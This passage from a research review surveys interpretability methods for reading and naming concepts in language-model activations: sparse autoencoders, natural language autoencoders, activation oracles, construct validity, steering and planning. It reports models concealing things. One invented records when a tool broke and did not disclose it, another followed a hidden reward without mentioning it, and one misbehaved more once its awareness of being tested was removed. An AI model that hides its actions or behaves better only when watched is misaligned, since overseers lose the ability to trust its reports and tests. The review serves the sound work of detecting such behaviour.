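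| Peng, Kleinberg and Garg | A small dictionary and five larger ones | Two embedding models | About 70% of 4,096 features found in all five |

Seventy per cent of 4,096 is fewer than 3,000 features, or about 2% of the largest dictionary. The other 98% could differ completely between training runs without affecting the result. By the recovery principle, a small dictionary should contain mostly common features, which SAEs find reliably. The 30% figure also includes the long tail of rare features, where Korznikov and colleagues found that recovery breaks down. So both sides could be right about the dictionaries they studied. It remains open whether the rare features would also become consistent between training runs in large enough and well enough trained dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose saw less agreement as dictionaries grew, whereas the atomic theory predicts a growing stable core. Peng, Kleinberg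 and Garg suggest testing the theory on activations inside language models as a next step.

All three studies compare SAEs with other SAEs. Agreement between SAEs is good evidence that a feature reflects a regular pattern in the activations, but, like a probe's accuracy, it does not show that the model relies on that pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues also checked the effect on GPT-2's predictions. Because an embedding model generates no text, that check has no direct equivalent there.

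### Why a goal or a value may have no feature

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't ensure that a goal or a value is a single feature. Training reduces the error in reconstructing activations one at a time. A feature for commas can reduce that error as well as a feature for an intention can, and commas are far more common. If a goal mattered only in unusual situations, such as when a model had the chance to disable its own monitoring, it would be among the rare concepts that SAEs capture least reliably.

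A goal that was always present could be just as hard to find. If pursuing it added the same vector to every activation, training could put that vector into the constant c, where it adds nothing to the penalty, and no feature would represent it. A general aim could also be spread over several narrower features. A wish to please the user might appear as one feature for praising poems and another for agreeing about politics, with no sign that the two are related. Or the model might not represent its values in its activations at all. A model that ranks honesty above politeness could have features for both but store the ranking in the weights that determine how later layers respond to them.

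Even a feature described as "deception" may represent only the concept, not the model's own conduct, and the autoencoder's training loss is the same in both cases.

Using SAEs for discovery is safest when researchers can check the results by other means, as they can with surprising headlines. They have no such check for the goals of ordinary models, so they have tried SAEs on models with planted objectives.

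## In whose words is a discovered feature described?

Someone has to name feature 4,217 of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) "deception" before a researcher can cite it as evidence that a model deceives people. Researchers who build a probe choose a concept and then look for a direction that matches it. Training an SAE only postpones the choice of categories, because researchers still have to find a concept to match each direction it produces.

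### Automated labelling

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to name by hand, so researchers usually leave the job to a language model. Feldhus and Kopf trace the standard procedure to work at OpenAI in 2023:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and save the passages in which the feature is most active.
2. Show these passages to another language model and ask what they have in common. The answer, such as "legal clauses", becomes the feature's description.
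3. Give the description to a *simulator*, a language model that has to predict how active the feature will be on each token of some new passages.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect description scores 1.

The OpenAI team used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of an early language model, GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or higher. Researchers have since applied the procedure to SAE features, which are often easier to describe than neurons. Feldhus and Kopf warn that the descriptions tend to be too general and depend on the wording of the request. A high score may also partly reflect the simulator's ability to spot patterns.

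A high score can also go to the wrong concept. Suppose a feature is active whenever a character denies an accusation, and that most characters who do so in the test passages are lying. One labelling model proposes "lying" and another proposes "denying an accusation". The invented test set has 100 passages of four kinds (1 means active and 0 inactive):

| Kind of passage | Number | Feature | Prediction from "lying" | Prediction from "denying an accusation" |
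|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief swore he had never touched the money. | 49 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The bus was late again. | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The nurse truthfully denied the theft. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The con man promised to double their savings. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

"Denying an accusation" scores 1 and "lying" scores 0.96, so two concepts fit one direction almost equally well. This is the converse of Klein's argument about probes, which showed that several directions can fit one concept equally well. A researcher who had seen only the label "lying" would have no reason to reject it, yet it would score −1 on a set made up of honest denials and false promises. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same point about automated labels, which may fail when the data change if they capture only a correlate of what the feature does.

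Even the better label describes only the texts that activate the feature, not what the model does with the information. To find out, some researchers also steer the model with the feature and check whether the output fits the description.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic presented a method that does without a dictionary. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes each activation in a few lines of English and then rebuilds the activation from those lines. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three Claude models. Each NLA consists of two modified copies of the model it describes:

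- The *verbalizer* receives an activation h in place of the embedding of one token in its prompt. The rest of the prompt asks for a description, and the verbalizer writes four or five short snippets.
- The *reconstructor* is a copy of the model that ends at the layer from which h came. It reads the snippets but never sees h. A learned formula turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ.

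Training tries to make the average squared error as small as possible:

loss = average of ||h − ĥ||²

Because this number is hard to interpret alone, the researchers report the *fraction of variance explained*:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the loss is 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variance. Always guessing the mean would give 0.

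Training has two stages. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of a word. They therefore gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, passages that broke off at random points and asked it to list the features that a language model would use to predict the next words, focusing on what that model "must be 'thinking about'". They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations at the break, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this first, supervised stage, the NLAs explained about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

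The second stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each into an estimate. If one description leads to an error of 0.2 and another to an error of 0.5, training makes descriptions like the first more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to make better estimates from the descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its original way of writing, because the loss doesn't require readable English. By the end, the NLAs explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

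The descriptions are therefore in the words that one Claude model used when it guessed what another model might be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this brings in unknown biases, and the style of the summaries survives reinforcement learning. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) describes an experiment on a small Qwen model that shows how much the summaries matter. Other researchers trained one NLA on ordinary summaries and another on deliberately implausible ones. After reinforcement learning, the two explained almost the same share of the variance, 0.70 and 0.68, but an AI judge found 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the other's. Reinforcement learning had lowered the ordinary NLA's figure from 21%.

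### Two uses of the descriptions

The best evidence for the method comes from a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In all five such conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language well before the model switched to it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

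This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Anyone with access to the data could check this finding without trusting the NLA.

Another experiment tested whether a description captured something that affected the model's choices. The user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description at the end of that line, where the reward was prominent, and changed "rewarded" to "penalized". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

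steering direction = reconstruction of the edited text − reconstruction of the original text

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added this direction to the model's activation at that one token, the model gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random direction. They had used the same technique to change a rhyme the model was about to write, but in that case the edited text contained the new rhyme word. Here the edited text did not specify which number to choose, so they conclude that the description captured a belief about the situation.

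"Belief" may be too strong a word. Šekrst and Geld point out that the steering could work like an extra instruction in the prompt, and that a representation of the task or a tendency towards certain outputs would respond to steering in the same way. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Asking questions of an activation

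Researchers who have a specific question about a model's activations can put it to an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer such questions. Its training examples come from conversations in which the right answer is known. For instance, if an instruction tells the assistant to talk about quantum mechanics, the oracle learns to answer questions about the assistant's topic from the activations that come after the instruction. An oracle is like a probe for any concept that can be put into a question.

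The researcher must therefore think of the question, as with a probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask whether the model took its English-speaking user to be Russian. The oracle can also guess its answer from the question. In their tests, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked why a model had answered a request about electronic locks as it did, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

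Other results are mixed. In the LessWrong post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle was barely above chance (AUROC 0.55) at predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B. The same post reports a modest success, in which the oracle predicted neighbouring words in a model's reasoning better than a language model that saw only the text. Denamganaï recounts that oracles have recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that appeared nowhere in the conversation. Yet many benchmarks for such methods can be solved from the conversation alone, and some correct answers come from the describing model's own knowledge. An NLA has the same weakness, because its verbalizer is a full language model and can infer things that the activation does not contain.

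### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading, which they call *confabulation*. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The researchers had another Claude model extract the checkable claims from many descriptions and compare them with the texts. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

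Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstruction. These changes should have ruined the reconstruction if the verbalizer and reconstructor were communicating in a hidden code, so the ordinary meaning of the descriptions seems to carry most of the information.

The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout the training of the Claude NLAs. But in smaller models from three families, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that as training went on, descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behavior but also included more unsupported details. A training signal based on the range of activations a description could fit, instead of a single activation, preserved the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in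 false details.

All these checks compare a description with a text. Nobody can check a claim about what the model was thinking in the same way.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, counts an explanation as good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". Šekrst and Geld object that this is the wrong test. They imagine a description in two parts. The first lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second explains that the model is choosing a gentler way to give bad news. The listed words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

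In Šekrst and Geld's terms, the first part *identifies* the activation and the second *characterizes* it by stating its role. Words improve a description's reconstruction score if they bring the estimate closer to the activation, whether or not they are true. They find support for this in one of Anthropic's experiments. Deleting true claims from the descriptions harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both results would be expected if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject and true claims are usually the closest.

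Denamganaï tested the objection on a released NLA for a Qwen model. For each activation, Denamganaï gave the reconstructor the NLA's own description and some rival texts, and measured which text produced the reconstruction closest to the real activation. The NLA's description did better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the rival was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original did better only 60.2% of the time, which isn't clearly above chance with 35 conversations. On average, changing one claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, whereas lightly rewording the description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees.

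Denamganaï acknowledges a weakness in the test, which assumes that the NLA's description is true. Such descriptions often contain false details, and there is no reason to expect a reconstructor to do better with one false claim than with another. The test also covers only claims about the conversation. Still, if the difference between trademark and copyright barely affects the reconstruction, a good reconstruction is weak evidence for any single word in the description, including "deception".

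Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can reply that they never relied on reconstruction alone. They treat the descriptions as hypotheses, look for recurring themes and check each important finding by other means. In one case, a rigged calculator gave Claude Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, also found signs of an early answer ending in 91. Some descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers had to decide what the word referred to, and they took it to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

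Šekrst and Geld accept that these checks are sound but argue that they are hardest to carry out where researchers most need them. Researchers can confirm a guess about language switching by finding faulty training data, but they have no record of an ordinary model's hidden goals to check a guess against. When researchers made tests more realistic, the NLA's measurements of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of "artificial-looking prompt" would have changed in the same way.

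They propose a version of the reward experiment that takes less work, as a routine check. A researcher would edit the part of a description that states what the activation does. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score never supported that part. If it changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the description implies. This would identify many empty claims, though the reward experiment shows that several interpretations can remain possible after a successful test.

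### Later tests

A correct description of how part of a prompt affects a model's behaviour should help someone predict what happens when that part changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), using behaviour that no one had planted. In one example, a Gemma model misread a short program that called a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the parameters were renamed "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or the automatic labels of active SAE features.

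None of the three tools improved predictions for either of the two models in the study. The NLA's descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but an AI judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. For everyday behaviour, NLAs may therefore rarely give the kind of explanation that Šekrst and Geld worry about. The same kinds of tools have done better in audits of models with planted behaviours.

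NLAs can still bring out information that a model does not report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a Qwen model to estimate the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. The model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, for almost all of 32 ways of asking. In another test, the model invented records because a tool was broken, and did not disclose this. Some of the NLA descriptions nevertheless contained phrases such as "mock license records". Such descriptions can help an auditor decide where to look, even if they don't establish what the model intended.

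More training doesn't reliably make the descriptions more useful. Scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests rose during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became less informative about the period of a book and how the model had solved a maths problem, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that details useful for rebuilding an activation displace details useful to an auditor.

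They also tried rewarding true claims directly, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Fifty rounds of this at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using the reward throughout training made them vague. The judge compared each claim with the text and with likely continuations of it. They told it to ignore any claim it could not check this way, including those about the model's inner state.

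## How can one show that a representation is the concept it is named after?

Psychologists measured intelligence and anxiety for decades without agreeing on what either one is. They had no independent record of who had the property or how much, and researchers who call a direction "deception" have the same problem. In the 1950s, psychologists worked out what kind of evidence could justify a name without such a record.

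### Construct validity

An employer can use a block puzzle to select applicants without a theory of what the puzzle measures, as long as the scores predict how well people later do the job. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses cases where researchers accept no such outcome as the standard for judging a test. Anxiety, for example, is a *construct*, an attribute that psychologists postulate to explain what people do. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a test measures the construct it is named after.

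They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.) That is enough to predict sweaty palms, but if a researcher claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone can reply that it measures academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.45 with how tense other students find the person and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career goals. Of the two interpretations, only a theory of anxiety can explain this whole pattern.

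Cronbach and Meehl use the term *nomological network* for the relations that a theory predicts between a construct, other constructs and observations. The more of these relations a measure fits, the stronger the case that it measures the construct it is named after. But if a predicted correlation does not appear, the researcher cannot tell whether the problem is the measure, the other measure it was compared with, or the theory.

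Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. They point out that every score reflects the method of measurement as well as the trait. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices, probably because the raters' general impression influenced both. Researchers therefore need to measure at least two traits with at least two methods. *Convergent* evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, while *discriminant* evidence is a lack of strong agreement between measures of different traits.

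A well-known test of "social intelligence" had no discriminant evidence, meaning evidence that it measured something distinct from general mental ability. Three of its parts (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states) correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental ability.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers have built a probe for evaluation awareness. Benchmarks often share a layout, with numbered questions and lettered options, so the probe might be detecting *benchmark formatting* instead. The researchers build a second probe for formatting. They also have an AI judge read the model's written reasoning on the same prompts and rate how far the model treats each prompt as a test and how much it comments on the layout. That gives four measurements and six correlations between them. The table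 shows two possible outcomes (all the numbers are invented):

| Measurements compared | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness probe and awareness rating | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Formatting probe and formatting rating | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Awareness probe and formatting probe | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Awareness rating and formatting rating | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Awareness probe and formatting rating | 0.15 | 0.60 |
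| Formatting probe and awareness rating | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Outcome A supports the name "evaluation awareness". The probe's awareness scores correlate with the judge's awareness ratings at 0.60, which is stronger than any correlation between awareness and formatting, even when the same method measured both. Outcome B refutes the name, because the awareness probe's scores correlate twice as strongly with the judge's formatting ratings as with its awareness ratings, and they are nearly the same as the formatting probe's scores. A researcher who calculated only the first row would still have found a positive correlation in outcome B and might have reported it as support.

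A high correlation between measures of awareness and formatting doesn't always mean the representation is misnamed, though. If the model recognises tests by their layout, even perfect measures of the two would be correlated. To separate them, researchers would need tests that look like ordinary requests and ordinary requests that look like tests, the same remedy Klein used for nuisance attributes.

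Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, applied construct validation to directions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They studied six occupational roles that a developer might assign to a model. For each role, they took the model's activations while it answered 90 questions in that role and subtracted its activations on the same questions without a role. They repeated this 30 times and got nearly the same vector for a given role each time.

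The researchers chose some roles because they would be hard to tell apart. The vectors for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law were still about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama. The researchers also compared vectors computed from questions inside a role's field with vectors computed from questions outside it. In Qwen, the average cosine was 0.79 for the same role and 0.37 for different roles. In Llama, it was 0.77 and 0.55. But both vectors in each comparison came from the same procedure, so their agreement is closer to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability (agreement between similar methods) than to validity.

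Discriminant evidence may be missing because the model itself does not keep two concepts apart, even if the measures are sound. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) may describe such a case. It compares the direction for whether an argument is logically valid with the direction for whether its content is plausible. The two are very similar in the layers where both steer the model well, whereas the direction for harmlessness is not similar to them there.

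### Interventions

Correlations can't show that a model uses a representation. Neuroscientists can stimulate or silence parts of a brain, but they can rarely change one mental state without changing others. Researchers can come much closer to isolating a single change in a neural network, because they can set any activation to any value.

Researchers can also ablate, or remove, a direction and see whether a behaviour stops. If it does, the direction contributed to the behaviour, but perhaps in a more general way than its name suggests. For example, removing a direction that the model needs in order to follow any instruction would also stop it from following instructions to deceive. If the behaviour continues, the direction may still matter, because other parts of the network can compensate for its loss. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists this *self-repair* among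 the reasons why interventions don't give clean information.

**Steering.** If adding a direction changes the output as expected, the direction can influence the behaviour. Other directions may do so equally well, however. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For small pushes, adding a vector v to an activation changes the output by roughly Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each number in the activation. If there is a vector v₀ that has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then:

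J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

The vectors v and v + v₀ therefore steer the model the same way, although they point in different directions. In two models, adding random vectors at right angles to a steering vector barely changed its effect on traits such as politeness.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared vectors computed by two different methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart but produced text with similar scores. This result is less convincing because the similar scores may mean that neither vector had much effect. If both had a strong effect, two vectors that far apart should push sentiment in opposite directions.

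**Swapping activations.** Researchers can also copy an activation from one input into the model's processing of another, which is called *activation patching*. Suppose a model treats prompt A as a test and prompt B as an ordinary request. If copying A's activation at some layer into B makes the model treat B as a test, the activation contains what made the difference. The model produced the copied values itself, so patching is less likely than steering to put it in a state that never normally occurs. But the activation also contains everything else that distinguishes the two prompts.

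To test a single direction, researchers can replace only the part of an activation that lies along it with the same part from another input. This can mislead them because, as Sampedro Mazon and colleagues note, an intervention may work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose activations have two numbers. The first is 1 for tests and −1 for ordinary requests, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but the output would change if it were anything else. A test then has the activation (1, 0) and an ordinary request has (−1, 0). Replacing the ordinary request's part along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the test's part turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). This changes the output, so the diagonal direction seems to carry the model's awareness of tests, even though the model never uses the second number to represent anything.

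Steering a model far enough in any direction can change its output, so researchers compare the direction they are testing with random ones. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions, using the same directions on several kinds of wrong answer. Among errors that a model did not repeat consistently, steering turned an additional 44%, 30% and 18% into "I don't know". With random directions that disturbed the models' other predictions equally, the increases were only 7%, 9% and 1%.

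On questions that a model had sometimes answered correctly, steering also turned 11%, 3% and 3% of wrong answers into right ones. Random directions did so about as often (6%, 6% and 9%), so this effect was not specific to the chosen direction.

A direction that outperforms a random one has some special property, but it may not represent the named concept. Comparison with related concepts is a harder test, so Sampedro Mazon and colleagues scored each steered answer against the descriptions of all six roles. In Qwen, steering raised the share of answers that fully expressed the intended role from 9.3% to 32.0%, a gain 24.7 percentage points larger than the average change for the other five roles. Llama's role vectors had also been stable and distinct, but steering with them produced a gain of at most 7 points. A vector for French also steered Qwen but not Llama, so the problem may lie in how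 Llama responds to this kind of steering rather than in the role vectors.

### Reading a concept and steering towards it

The main finding of Sadeghi and Becker, from November 2026, is that the direction that reads a concept best is not the one that steers towards it best. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, plus some noise *n* that varies from text to text. The second number is just *n*:

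- concept present: (1 + *n*, *n*)
- concept absent: (*n*, *n*)

The difference of means is (1, 0). The best reading direction is (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the noise and leaves exactly 1 or 0. But the concept has no effect on the second number, so half of the change made by steering along (1, −1) is irrelevant to the concept.

Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between these two types, using the formula:

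direction = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

μ⁺ − μ⁻ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary among texts with the same label, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the researcher chooses. In the example, if *n* has a variance of 1, the formula gives a direction proportional to (1 + λ, −1). This direction is close to the best reading direction when λ is near 0 and close to the difference of means when λ is large.

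They tested the directions on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted steering strength so that every direction disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, reading worked best at a fairly small λ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the difference of means. Steering worked best at a larger λ, closer to the difference of means.

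How well the best reading direction steered the model, compared with the difference of means, depended on the concept. For truthfulness, it had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. A direction between them steered sentiment better than either, but its advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for reading and steering.

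So finding one direction that reads a concept and another that steers it does not show that either direction does both. Weak steering is also little evidence that a direction is a poor probe. The study also qualifies Venkatesh and Kurapath's result. Many directions may steer alike, but some steer considerably better than others at the same level of side effects.

Steering a feature can also change concepts that the feature doesn't seem to represent. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with a known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area, then looked for these four concepts in the features of several types of SAE for two small models. Most features responded to only one concept, though it usually took about ten features to capture a concept fully. By the usual standards, the SAEs had separated the concepts well.

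Mueller and colleagues then steered the models with the best feature for each concept and measured the effects with probes at the last layer. They calculated:

selectivity = change in the target concept ÷ total change in the other concepts

Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the others. If steering towards the past tense changed tense by 2 and the other concepts by a total of 4, selectivity would be 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects usually added up to more than the intended effect. Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that the features did not interfere with one another. The side effects may occur because the features that detect a concept in a text are not the ones that control it in the output.

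Each feature was set to five times its highest normal value, and a smaller increase might have been more selective. Even so, these were simple concepts with exact labels, whereas researchers who look for goals or values often don't have a list of the other concepts to check for side effects.

### Does the definition have to come first?

All these tests require some idea of what the named concept should and should not do. Researchers disagree about where that idea should come from.

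Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for writing down the network of expected relations before building any test. For reasoning, the network could start from a well-supported theory of human cognitive abilities, which relates reasoning to specific tasks, such as continuing a number series, and to other abilities, such as working memory. The network specifies which correlations to look for and makes it harder to adjust the definition to fit the results.

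Current practice suggests that this discipline is needed. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested. Definitions in alignment benchmarks, such as that of "harmlessness", were often contested.

The best-developed theories describe people, so they may not fit language models. Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in a language model. Lin (2027) notes in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a model may agree with the statement "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and a body that can be harmed. Lin proposes defining computational counterparts that keep a concept's theoretical role without assuming the human mechanism. However, researchers have not yet agreed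 on what that role is for a model's goals. Even within psychology, Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few researchers follow the field's own advice to test their measures against a nomological network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Cronbach and Meehl did not expect researchers to start with a finished definition. In their example, the concept of temperature and its measure improved together. The concept began with the observation that some things feel hotter than others. Mercury expanded roughly in line with these feelings, and people agreed more about thermometer readings than about what they felt. Thermometers also led people to new regularities. For example, different samples of a material melt at nearly the same reading. A theory of moving particles later explained these regularities, and the sense of touch, the original standard, became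 unimportant.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) similarly recommends that researchers studying language models rename or refine a construct that fails validation. Some neuroscientists also argue that everyday categories such as attention and emotion may have to change if they don't match how the brain works.

The history of temperature supports this approach by showing that a science can start with a vague concept and arrive at a precise one. But people could check thermometers against melting points and gas pressures. Researchers know few comparable regularities for a direction in a language model, and without them, they can excuse any result by revising the concept. The revised concept may also no longer serve its original purpose. If researchers redefine "evaluation awareness" as a response to exam-like layouts, their probe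 may become accurate but no longer help them find out whether the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested.

A third option is to set the question aside and judge methods by their practical value. Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes this view and recommends *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks that stand in for a larger safety goal. The team spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but reports that it learned far more about how useful SAEs are from practical tasks.

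Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. After Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed this direction from a single pair of prompts and did not need a theory of awareness to show that the original result overstated how well the model behaves.

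The team recognises that a method can do well on a proxy task for the wrong reason. A lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks about lying could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more broadly that improving a score tends to replace the attempt to understand the model.

The name still matters in the audit because it affects how to interpret the 8%. If subtracting the direction made the model less suspicious of tests, the 8% is a better guide to its behaviour in real use. If it also weakened the model's restraint in general, some of the 8% is a side effect. Google DeepMind calls telling these effects apart a core difficulty. Doing so takes the kinds of discriminant evidence and controls that psychologists and interpretability researchers use to justify a name.

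In a companion post, Google DeepMind says interpretability should help establish whether a model that has done something harmful was scheming or merely confused. Investigators could collect evidence for either explanation without a complete theory of scheming, but they would at least have to agree on what distinguishes scheming from confusion.

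## What has been found when researchers look for planning?

A model that completes a rhyming couplet has to end its line on a word that rhymes and makes sense. It could improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan, choosing the last word first and writing a line that leads to it. The finished couplet may look the same either way, so researchers have to examine the model's activations to tell which method it used.

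### The rhyme experiment

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written the second line. The researchers had expected to find improvisation.

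They found these features with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to one output token. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), introduces the method, which has four steps:

1. Train a *replacement model*, in which a network called a transcoder does the work of the MLPs. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it predicts what the MLPs will output instead of rebuilding its own input. This one had 30 million features.
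2. Run the replacement model on a single prompt. Copy the attention patterns from the original model, and add a correction wherever the two models' activations differ.
3. Calculate how much each active feature directly raises or lowers each later feature and the output, and delete the weak links.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand, and name the groups.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. In the couplet, it leads from the sound of "grab it" to "rabbit" and "habit", and then to the last word of the second line.

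The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues then tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line no longer made a comparison with "like", which fits a second graph in which the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons just before Claude wrote "like". In a poem about moonlight, adding a feature for "green" changed the second line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 random poems, Claude ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, steering worked only at the line break.

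The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, possibly because Claude does not always plan or because the transcoder lacks features for some words. They also report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples were chosen from the successes.

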